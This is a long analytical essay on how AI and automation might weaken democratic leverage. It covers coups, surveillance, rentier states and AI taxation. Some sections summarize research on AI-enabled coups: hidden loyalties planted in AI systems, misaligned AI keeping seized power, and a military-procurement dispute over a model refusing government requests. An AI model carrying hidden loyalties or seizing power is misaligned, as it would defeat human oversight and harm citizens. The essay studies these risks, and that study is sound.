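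Chenoweth discusses two possible reasons why protest movements now succeed less often. Governments may have learned to divide and discredit movements early. Movements may also rely too much on marches, which social media makes easy to organize, instead of strikes, which take longer to prepare but do more damage. Surveillance technology may have contributed, but the decline began before most governments had useful AI, so the decline is poor evidence about automation.

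### Seoul and Beijing

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, and the military banned all political activity. Under the constitution, a majority of the 300 members of the National Assembly could cancel martial law. The outcome therefore depended on whether 151 members could enter the chamber and vote before soldiers stopped them.

An officer at the capital's defense command didn't know why special forces wanted to fly into restricted airspace. He repeatedly refused them clearance, which delayed their helicopters by more than half an hour. The soldiers who reached the building broke windows and pushed against barricades, but they did not fire on the staff and citizens in their way. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the members out, and that he had not carried out the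 order. Yoon denied giving it. At about one in the morning, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave in before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the resistance of citizens and the reluctance with which soldiers and police had followed orders.

Obedient machines might have reached the chamber before enough members did. Yoon had told very few people about his plan, presumably to prevent leaks, so most of the soldiers arrived without knowing what they were there to do. A president with an automated force could also have rehearsed the operation in secret.

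In Beijing in 1989, refusal within the army delayed the use of force but did not prevent it. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. When other units entered the city on May 20, crowds surrounded their trucks and argued with the soldiers, and the army pulled back. The leadership replaced Xu, who later served five years in prison, and assembled roughly 200,000 troops from around the country. On the night of June 3, soldiers shot their way to the square, and men from Xu's old army did much of the killing. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to a few thousand.

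China's leaders could do without Xu Qinxian, the general who refused to lead his troops against the Tiananmen protesters in 1989, because they had many other generals. In selectorate theory, their winning coalition was small compared with the selectorate, the pool from which they could draw replacements. But they still needed two weeks to clear the square, and they brought in far more soldiers than the task required, partly in case others disobeyed. With automated forces, they could have acted sooner and without those soldiers.

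In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people marched past police and militia who had prepared for violence. The party leadership in Berlin gave no clear instruction to attack, and local commanders held back. Replacing the police and militia with machines would not have removed this hesitation among those in charge, because someone would still have had to order the attack.

### Seizing power with obedient machines

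Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country without winning over many others. The plotters might be political leaders, military officers or executives of an AI company. Today, all of them need cooperation from people who could refuse, but AI systems could make much of that cooperation unnecessary.

According to Davidson and colleagues, the danger depends on whom the systems obey and who can use the best ones. A head of state might openly insist on systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone involved in building a system might give it a hidden loyalty, which could persist as the armed forces and ministries adopted it. And a few people might have exclusive access to systems much more capable than anyone else's. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train systems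 to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most capable systems.

Exclusive access may be hard for outsiders to notice. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that develop them, which might use them for a long time without selling them. They warn that power could build up there undetected and disrupt democracy gradually or abruptly. Their proposals include confidential reports to governments and rules about which employees may use such systems. The reports would protect voters from a company's executives, but would protect them less if the danger came from the government receiving the reports.

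Much AI safety research aims to make systems reliably do what their operators want. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) distinguishes a takeover by misaligned AI, which pursues goals its operators do not share, from a takeover by the humans who control AI. Making AI more obedient reduces the risk of the first kind of takeover but could increase the risk of the second if nothing limits what operators may order.

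In the comments on the essay by Davidson and colleagues, one reader argues that coup plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself. That prospect might deter a cautious plotter, but people who attempt coups already accept a high risk of prison or death.

If voters lost leverage slowly, as wages and tax revenue from work shrank over 20 years, they would have several elections in which to respond, whereas a coup of this kind could succeed in a night. Redistribution and wider ownership of companies would do little to prevent a coup, but inspections and divided control of armed systems might. A coup could also come before the slow loss of leverage, since it needs only premise 2.

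But an early coup would leave the new rulers dependent on the people they had just disenfranchised. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, a general strike like the one that defeated the Kapp Putsch could stop the economy. Armed machines could protect a power station from strikers, but the rulers would still need engineers to run it. The engineers might work for them anyway, because strikers run out of money and fear arrest, and most dictatorships have managed to keep people at work.

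### Keeping crowds from forming

Soldiers have to decide whether to shoot only once a crowd has gathered. Police who can identify protesters from camera footage may be able to arrest the organizers of the next protest before a crowd forms. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition has worked this way in China.

The researchers collected records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news sources reported between 2014 and 2020, and matched them with local governments' purchases from facial-recognition companies. Their main comparison follows each of China's prefectures, which typically have several million inhabitants, from one quarter to the next, adjusting for nationwide trends and for local income, population and government revenue. After unrest rose by about 18 events (one standard deviation), local police agencies signed about 0.7 more contracts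 for facial-recognition AI in the following quarter (about 0.20 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter.

Unrest and police spending could still share a cause, such as a local property boom. Beraja and colleagues therefore made a second estimate using only the part of unrest they could predict from local weather on days when protests were also happening elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep people at home without affecting the police budget. The second estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. However, the method divides the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 different divisions was 0.24. The smaller figures are probably safer to rely on.

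To test whether the purchases worked, the study looked at weather that usually goes with more unrest. Such weather had a weaker effect on unrest in prefectures whose police had already accumulated more AI. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no such difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect how rich or modern a prefecture was. Police agencies that bought more facial recognition also hired fewer officers afterward, and a larger share of those new officers worked at desks. This is direct evidence that a government can use AI to control its population with fewer police.

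The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49 percent more software, much of it for private customers, and they became about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression thus funded innovation in this industry, although von Knebel suggested that democracies have lasted partly because they innovate better than autocracies.

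Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their measure of unrest depends on news reports, and surveillance that frightens protesters might also frighten people who would tell reporters about the protests. Facial recognition has not prevented all large protests. In November 2022, people in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities demonstrated against COVID lockdowns, many holding up blank sheets of paper. Police later traced and detained some of them, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Even after a camera identifies a protester, an officer still has to make the arrest.

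### Repairs, rivals and refusals

An automated force would need people to maintain and supply it, at least at first. In 2011, the US Air Force needed about 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock. But a mechanic has less leverage than a soldier facing a crowd. He may not know whether the drone he is repairing will patrol a border or fire on strikers. If he quits in protest, the rest of the fleet may keep flying for weeks, which gives the government time to replace him. Half an hour mattered in Seoul, but a refusal to do repairs would take longer than that to have an effect.

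Many rulers divide their armed forces so that no commander can overthrow them, as Saudi Arabia does by keeping a national guard separate from its army. In a democracy, separate forces can also stop a president who tries to stay in power illegally. AI could weaken this protection if the forces share a model. Suppose a plotter has a 10 percent chance of gaining control of each of three forces. If the forces use unrelated systems, the chance of controlling all three is 0.1 percent. If they all use the same AI model, it could be close to 10 percent. Governments will be tempted to buy one model for everyone because it is cheaper and makes it easier for the forces to work together.

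Developers could also build systems that refuse unlawful orders, as armies already expect soldiers to do when an order is plainly criminal. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should refuse to break important laws even when the people they work for tell them to. They consider this especially important for agents working for governments. A machine might be better at refusing than a frightened young soldier because it would not fear a court-martial.

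It is hard to build a machine that refuses illegal orders, because someone must decide what the law requires. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law by formal decree, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that he had violated the constitution. A system that obeyed every official order until a court objected would have helped him. If the system judged the decree for itself, the people who trained it would have great influence over when a government may use force. Whoever controls the training could also make the system stop refusing orders, which nobody can do overnight with an army of conscripts.

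### The law in late 2026

No treaty bans autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed limits in Geneva since 2014, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks. Those talks mainly concern war, so a resulting treaty might not cover machines that a government used against its own citizens. In the United States, a 2023 Pentagon directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It allows fully autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them, and the Pentagon can change the directive without asking Congress.

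An American law from 1878 generally keeps federal troops out of police work, but the Insurrection Act lets the president make exceptions. Neither law sets a minimum number of humans for an operation. Rules for police robots are mostly local. In 2016, police in Dallas used a remote-controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots this way, but reversed the decision a week later after public protest.

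Since February 2025, the European Union has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. The ban does not apply to national security. The United States has no comparable national law. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but government agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers. Agencies could use AI to turn this data into a record of millions of people's movements, possibly without breaking any law.

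The US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, came into dispute over these gaps. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted the department to rule out using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, which allowed it to keep Claude out of military contracts, including other contractors' work.

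The department had relied on two laws, and the courts have split. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation because she found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind the first designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary," while the law behind the second covers "any person." According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, this difference was central to the appeals court's reasoning.

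The court's reasons bear directly on machines that refuse orders. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government gave evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the judges found this fear reasonable even though Anthropic had no hostile intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The judges considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

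In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, described Anthropic's restrictions as much broader than the two the company had asked for, complaining that its terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management. His remarks appear in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which also cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

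Anthropic's refusal resembles General Xu's more than that of the soldiers in Seoul, because the government had other suppliers. It had awarded contracts of the same size to Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. One can also object to such refusals on democratic grounds, because voters elect the president and Congress but not Anthropic's directors. If a company could veto military operations, citizens could not take that power away.

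Congress could meet that objection by passing laws that limit autonomous force and domestic surveillance, which would bind every supplier and the department itself. Until it does, a contract for "all lawful purposes" allows a wide range of uses. The appeals court did not decide whether an AI model may refuse a criminal order. But it accepted the possibility of refusal as a security risk, which gives companies that want military contracts a reason to sell models that refuse less often.

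## Governments that do not depend on taxing their people

An army of machines still costs money. Most governments raise money by taxing what people earn and buy, which gives rulers a reason to want productive citizens and gives citizens the option of refusing to pay. Rentier states instead get most of their income from a resource such as oil. They are the closest available test of how governments behave when they don't need their people's money.

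### Taxes in exchange for influence

Rulers have sometimes traded political influence for taxes because taxpayers knew more about their own incomes than officials did. Suppose a town's merchants earn 100 a year. The king's officials can find only 30 of it, and if they seize half of what they find, the king gets 15. If the merchants declared everything and paid a tax of 25 percent, he would get 25. The merchants would then pay 10 more than before, so they will agree only in return for something worth at least 10 to them, such as a say in whether the king goes to war. The king will agree if he values sole control of that decision at less than 10. But if his officials could find all of the merchants' income, he could seize 50 without their agreement.

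Charles Tilly argues in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers who needed money for war differed in how much they bargained with their subjects. They negotiated more where wealth came from trade and relied more on force where it came from peasants' land. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), David Stasavage finds that rulers around the world tended to share power with councils where they lacked officials who could measure what people produced. Chinese emperors had such officials early and taxed farmers without consulting an assembly. Margaret Levi argues in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that even modern governments rely partly on goodwill, because people pay taxes more readily when they believe that the government keeps its promises and that their neighbors are paying too.

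The history has important exceptions. In *Taxation and the Coercive Origins of Consent and Representation* (2013), Boucoyannis points out that Americans won representation by overthrowing British rule, not by making their taxes conditional on it. Her later book, *Kings as Judges* (2021), argues that medieval England developed a strong parliament because its kings were powerful enough to make nobles attend and pay. In France, kings were weaker, nobles escaped most direct taxes, and the national assembly did not meet between 1614 and 1789.

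Slantchev and Kravitz (2018), in *No Taxation Without Administration*, offer an explanation of how tax revenue can rise without taxpayers gaining any influence. In their model, no institution limits what the Crown may take, but the Crown doesn't know how rich its subjects are. Better information lets it collect more while provoking less violent resistance. If they are right, software that could trace every payment would help a government raise taxes without making concessions.

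Timing also counts against the idea that governments granted mass voting in return for mass taxation. According to figures in *Weak States And Steady States* (2016), tax revenue in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain averaged about 12 percent of GDP around 1910 and 46 percent by 2000. Most men in these countries could already vote in national elections by 1910, decades before governments collected the higher taxes. Mass voting may have helped cause the increase, since voters wanted pensions and schools.

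Most workers have also lost the ability to hide their income. Employers have deducted income tax from most American wages since 1943 and from most British wages since 1944. These workers can't withhold taxes from a government they disapprove of unless they stop working. Voting rights have survived the loss of this leverage for eight decades, although governments still needed people's work and the revenue from it.

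### Whether oil hinders democracy

If rulers share power to obtain taxes, rulers with oil revenue should share less. Ross (2001) tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored political systems from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and adjusted for income, religion, earlier scores and other influences. Each additional percentage point of GDP that came from fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower five years later. Saudi Arabia's fuel exports were worth about 34 percent of GDP in 1995, which implies a score about 1.2 points lower than without them.

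Ross finds at least limited support for three explanations. First, governments with oil can tax little, spend generously on supporters and keep independent groups from forming. Second, they can pay for larger security forces. Third, growth based on oil may not produce the educated, specialized workers who elsewhere demanded a say in government. Only part of the first explanation involves bargaining over taxes, and that part is disputed. Ross quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the region had provoked revolts but not pressure for democracy.

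Michael Herb objected in *No Representation without Taxation?* (2005) that oil also makes countries richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic. A fair comparison would therefore set Saudi Arabia against the poorer country it would have been without oil. When Herb allowed for this, he found no consistent evidence that oil harmed democracy overall. Ross's own estimates imply that tripling a country's income raises its score by about 1.0 points, which would nearly cancel the 1.2 points that Saudi Arabia lost. But this assumes that oil income promotes democracy as much as other income does, which contradicts Ross's third explanation.

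A second problem is that oil states may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. When Ross compared each country only with its own past, oil's effect was no longer statistically significant. Most of his other variables lost significance too, so his 27 years of data may not have been enough for this method.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo collected data going back to 1800 for *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed each country over time and found no sign that oil and minerals harmed democracy. As resource income rose, democracy declined in eight of the 53 countries that relied on these resources and increased in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

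Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They compared countries with and without significant oil, because oil may still have held back a country that became slightly more democratic while its neighbors became much more so. From 1940 to 1980, the two groups became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person a year, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500.

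Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil profits. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts. According to one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. They concede that they can't prove the connection. Oil prices also soared in the 1970s, and democracy spread widely in the following two decades, so oil may have mattered only once other dictatorships began to fall.

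The size of the effect is also uncertain. In one version of their analysis, an increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. When they assumed that oil began to matter in 1984 instead of 1980, the estimate rose to 4.7 points. They think both figures are too low because each averages dictatorships with democracies, and other studies have found that oil has no average effect on democracies.

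Oil may have helped democracy in some places. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that dictatorships in Latin America were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. In *Crude Democracy* (2008), Dunning explains that a government with oil money can give voters what they want without taxing the rich, who then have less reason to support a coup. In the coup model described earlier, an elite that loses 30 percent of its income to taxes gains from a coup that destroys less than 30 percent. If oil paid for half of the benefits those taxes fund, the elite would gain only from a coup that destroyed less than 15 percent.

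Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, in *The Heterogeneous Effect of Oil Discoveries on Democracy* (2019), compared countries that found oil with weighted combinations of similar countries that did not. Most of the oil countries became less democratic than their comparison group, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Ross also concluded, in a later review summarized in Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Oil has therefore done more to keep dictators in power than to bring down established democracies. This supports the most modest conclusion of the argument about AI, that democracy would stop spreading, much better than it supports a forecast that existing democracies would break down.

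### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, after more than 60 years as an independent democracy. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and invests the state's oil income abroad. The resulting fund is worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. A budget guideline limits yearly withdrawals to about 3 percent of the fund, or roughly $9,000 per person. The government still taxes wages and charges a 25 percent sales tax on most goods. Norwegians have kept control of the fund, but the state has continued to need their work and their taxes throughout.

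Most oil states were not democracies when they began earning oil money, and some of their rulers shared it much more widely than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor while the president's circle became rich.

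In *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, during a rebellion by Marxists who hoped to win over the population. He built schools and clinics partly to keep people from joining them. Teodoro Obiang, who seized power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979, had more to fear from relatives and officers, and buying off a few rivals cost less than providing for everyone.

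Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would force rulers to share the wealth from AI, because surveillance and armed drones would make revolts easier to suppress. That is a reasonable inference from Eibl and Hertog's work. But Oman kept its welfare state after its rebellion ended in 1976, and when protests broke out again in 2011, the government promised 50,000 jobs. Benefits can outlast the threat that produced them, perhaps because people who have come to expect them may revolt if they lose them. That reason for keeping benefits would also weaken if governments could easily put down revolts.

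Qatar and Kuwait come closer to an automated economy, because foreigners do most of the work. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of Qatar's residents and cannot vote, while citizens receive free health care and often hold well-paid government jobs. In 2021, Qatar held its first elections for two thirds of the seats in its advisory legislature. It abolished these elections three years later, after a referendum in which officials reported 90 percent support. Kuwait had an elected parliament with real influence for most of the time since 1963, but its ruler suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years. These cases suggest that material comfort does little to produce democracy. They are weaker evidence about whether an established democracy would collapse, because neither country was a full democracy.

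### How far AI resembles oil

Drago and Laine call their version of the resource curse the "intelligence curse." They argue that a government that gets its money from AI would gain little by educating its people or keeping them healthy. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies.

| | Oil in a typical rentier state | AI in the United States |
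| --- | --- | --- |
| Labor needed | Little | Little, if machines can do most work |
| Number of producers | One or a few | A few leading developers |
| Who receives the profit | Mainly the government | Private companies and their shareholders |
| Whether it can move | The oil field can't | Software can, data centers can't |
| Competition | Countries without oil can't enter | Rivals can build similar models |
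| How long it lasts | Until the oil or the demand runs out | No natural limit |

The most important difference between American AI and oil in rentier states is that private companies own the AI. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil hindered democracy only after governments began to collect most of the profit. By a common definition that Ross quotes, a rentier state's money comes from abroad and goes directly to the state, and only a few people produce it. AI in the United States might come to meet the last condition, but many of its customers are American and its profits go to companies.

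A government that depended on a few AI companies would still have to collect taxes from them. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, describes how technology companies avoid taxes by moving ownership of software and other intangible assets to branches in low-tax countries. Boix made a similar point about wealth that can move abroad. AI companies would then resemble the merchants who could hide most of their income from the king, and the government might give them influence in exchange for their cooperation. It would still bargain over taxes, but with these companies instead of ordinary people.

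A government could avoid this by seizing the companies, as oil states did in the 1970s. This would be riskier than seizing an oil field, because AI chips become outdated within a few years and the state would need suppliers willing to sell it new ones and engineers willing to stay. Seizing the companies would also bring the country much closer to being a rentier state.

Competition could also weaken the analogy. Oil earns large profits partly because countries without it can't start producing it. If rivals could easily match the leading AI models, much of the benefit would go to customers, as Carvalho argues, and governments would have less profit to fund themselves with.

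AI is more worrying than oil because it has no natural limit. Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries partly because demand for oil may fall, and those industries need trained workers. A government funded by AI might never have to prepare for a time when it needed its people again.

### How much revenue depends on work

Governments are still far from funding themselves through AI. In the 2025 fiscal year, individual income taxes supplied about half of US federal revenue, payroll taxes a third, and corporate income taxes about 9 percent. Some individual income tax falls on dividends and other returns to capital, so taxes on work probably provide about two thirds of federal revenue. In the average rich country, social security contributions and individual income taxes provide about half of all tax revenue, and consumption taxes provide nearly a third.

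In the simple economy described earlier, the government could become far richer while depending far less on taxing workers. Suppose it takes 25 percent of wages and 15 percent of owners' income. At the start, workers pay 71 percent of all taxes. After capital has grown a hundredfold with an elasticity of 2, they pay 20 percent, and total tax revenue is 16 times as high because output has grown so much.

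*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines less extreme possibilities. It starts from official projections in which US federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent three decades later. In all four of its scenarios, AI leaves the debt smaller than projected, by 39 percentage points of GDP in one and by 49 in the other three. None of the scenarios produces the kind of fiscal crisis that Irwin and colleagues warn automation could cause.

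The budget improves mostly because spending grows more slowly than the economy. In the mildest scenario, where everyone's income grows in proportion, slower growth in spending accounts for 30 of the 39 points and higher revenue for only 2. Social Security payments to retirees, for example, rise with prices but not with other people's incomes. Dynan and colleagues doubt that governments would let spending fall this far behind, since most categories have kept pace with the economy in the past. If voters got their usual share of the gains, much of the improvement in the budget would disappear.

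The most severe scenario has 6 percent fewer workers and GDP 35 percent higher after 30 years, with all the extra income going to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only 15 percent of that income. They expect about half of it to come from new investments, which the government taxes at about 10 percent, and half from other profits, which it taxes at about 28 percent. They then lower the average to allow for evasion. If workers and owners in that fifth shared the extra income, the government would collect 25.9 percent of it, and debt would be 94 points lower instead of 49.

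Even in this scenario, existing wages continue, and if labor's share of income starts at 60 percent, it falls only to about 44 percent. Taxes on work would still provide roughly half of federal revenue. Such a government would have less reason to invest in its workers than governments do today, but it would still be far from able to ignore them.

### Replacing taxes on work

Governments could make up for lost taxes on wages by raising taxes on capital, consumption or AI itself. Higher taxes on capital would collect money from those who gain, but Dynan and colleagues note that they would also discourage investment, and would raise less if capital could move to lower-tax countries. Economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect governments to rely more on consumption taxes, which owners pay when they spend their profits. But once most people live on government payments, a consumption tax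 mainly takes back part of what the state gave them. Someone who receives $20,000 and spends it all on goods with a 25 percent sales tax gets $16,000 worth of goods and returns $4,000 to the government. Withholding that $4,000 would give them very little leverage over the government that pays their income.

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and developers usually bill for. With a 10 percent tax, a $100 bill would produce $10 for the government of the country where the customer used the model, so poorer countries without AI companies could also collect the tax. The firms that rent out computing power would check the developers' token counts.

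The proposal has a large gap because it taxes only final consumers. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no token tax, because it would be buying a business service. Falling prices would also shrink the revenue. If a model's price fell by 90 percent, people would have to use it ten times as much to keep revenue the same.

Even a perfect AI tax would not restore the influence people have when the government depends on their taxes. Irwin and colleagues worry that governments funded by AI taxes would lose interest in their citizens, as some rentier states have, yet the tax they propose would add to that revenue. They respond that it should be passed early, while voters still have influence. The tax could then fund benefits that people would defend later.

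A government could also set up a public fund to buy shares in AI companies and many others, then spend the returns on services or payments. Dynan and colleagues suggest that ownership may be politically safer than a tax. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, while selling off a public fund would face more obstacles. Companies also find it harder to avoid paying shareholders than to avoid paying taxes, since they usually avoid taxes to have more for their shareholders.

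A fund that replaced wages would have to be enormous. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, about as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest. At a return of 4 percent, the fund would need about $125 trillion, nearly twice the value of the US stock market in late 2025. If AI makes companies far more valuable, a much smaller initial investment would be enough, provided the government buys in before prices rise. Much of the increase may happen before AI companies sell shares to the public, so the fund might have to make risky investments in private companies.

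Someone also has to control the shares. If the government voted them, it would gain power over the companies and could use that power to reward allies. If individuals received shares they could sell, officials would have less control, but some people would sell cheaply and end up with nothing. Dynan and colleagues describe a compromise in which people hold claims on a public fund but can't sell the claims or borrow against them. This would protect people from their own mistakes and from pressure to sell, but they would depend on the government to honor the claims.

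### Alaska's dividend

Alaska is a partial example of a government that does not depend on taxing its people. In 1976, its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The legislature may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and began paying residents an equal yearly dividend in 1982. The payments were popular. In 1999, about 83 percent of voters rejected a proposal to use some of the fund's earnings to balance the state budget.

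Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and left Alaska with a large deficit. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued. In 2017, the state's supreme court ruled that the formula for calculating the dividend did not bind the legislature or the governor, who could decide the amount each year. Since 2018, a state law has allowed lawmakers to spend about 5 percent of the fund's value annually on dividends and government services together, so spending more on one leaves less for the other.

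| Year | Dividend per person |
| --- | --- |
| 1982 | $1,000 |
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2019 | $1,606 |
| 2022 | $3,284, including a one-time energy payment |
| 2024 | $1,702, including a one-time energy payment |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

After inflation, the 2025 payment was worth less than a third of the first one. The cuts hit poor families hardest. The 2016 veto cost a family of four about $4,100, which is 10 percent of a $40,000 income but 1 percent of a $400,000 income. An income tax could have raised the same money mainly from richer people, including workers who live in other states, but the state senate rejected a proposal for one in 2017.

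Alaskans defended the dividend. In 2018, they elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised to restore the full amount. The following year he proposed deep cuts to the state university and health care, partly to pay for it, and opponents began a campaign to recall him. Many residents wanted the dividend, public services and no income tax, and the state could not afford all three. Elected politicians reduced the dividend, so the reductions aren't evidence that Alaskans lost control of their government. Still, a single veto halved the payment even though it was popular and went to nearly everyone.

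The constitutional rule held up much better. The fund's principal survived the budget crisis, and the fund was worth more than $80 billion in 2025. Ownership protected the fund, as Dynan and colleagues would expect, but not each resident's share of the income. A country that wanted its AI dividend to last would have reason to put the payment itself in the constitution.

### Whether payments would give the state power over voters

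Kulveit and colleagues object that if people live on wealth the state distributes, the state gains economic leverage over them. In Venezuela, for example, the government distributed subsidized food to millions of households during the country's economic collapse and encouraged people to register for an identity card that gave access to benefits. At the 2018 presidential election, the ruling party set up stands near polling stations where voters could have their cards scanned, and many hoped for a bonus. Although the ballot was secret, a hungry family might still have feared losing food if it voted against the government.

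Payments can also make people more politically active. Andrea Campbell found in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that older Americans were once less politically active than younger adults, and that Social Security helped reverse this. It gave them income, free time and something to protect. When politicians threatened their benefits, many wrote to Congress. Recipients of aid for the poor, who are fewer and often face intrusive rules, have been much less successful in defending it.

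Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the payments are designed. Alaska's government can't easily take the dividend away from one critic, and cutting everyone's would anger nearly every voter. Venezuela's officials could deny food to particular families. Automatic, equal payments would be safer than benefits that officials can withhold from individuals, especially if AI makes critics easy to identify.

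American pensioners differ from a population without work. Dynan and colleagues attribute Social Security's strong political protection partly to the belief that workers have earned their pensions by contributing. People who had never worked could not say the same of an AI dividend, though they might feel they had a right to it as part owners. Pensioners also have working children and neighbors whose taxes the government needs. Alaska's dividend doesn't show how a population without work would fare either, because hardly anyone could live on $1,000 a year.

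In a fully automated economy, nearly every voter would receive payments, and a few companies would provide most of the money. Recipients could easily outvote the companies' owners. But the companies could threaten to move their profits abroad or stop investing, and voters would have no comparable threat between elections.

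## How concentrated wealth influences elected governments

A company can change government policy by threatening to move its investment elsewhere, without breaking a law or interfering with an election. Wealthy people and firms can also fund campaigns, hire lobbyists, own media outlets and supply knowledge that officials lack. If AI erodes democracy, it will probably do so by making these existing methods more powerful.

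### Campaigns, lobbyists and experts

American candidates need money for staff and advertising, so they have reason to please people who can give a lot. *Concentration of Campaign Contributions and the Impact of Wealth on the Political Process* reports that the share of US political contributions coming from the wealthy has grown nearly fivefold. Politicians who receive more of this money vote more often in line with wealthy people's interests. The researchers argue that the money changes how politicians vote, though donors also choose politicians who already agree with them.

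*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, describes an experiment in which a political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local supporters. The organization told some of the offices, chosen at random, that the supporters were campaign donors. Those offices made a member of Congress or a senior aide available more than three times as often as the others.

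AI could give owners much more to spend on elections. In the extreme scenario for 2030 by Korinek and colleagues, owners' income is 81 percent higher than it would have been without AI. In an economy the size of today's, that increase would be more than $9 trillion a year. Less than 0.2 percent of it would cover the cost of the 2024 federal elections, which was about $16 billion.

Campaign spending has a limited effect on how people vote, however. In a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, Kalla and Broockman estimated that ads and canvassing change almost nobody's choice of candidate in a typical general election, because most voters already know which party they prefer. Money probably matters more in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party.

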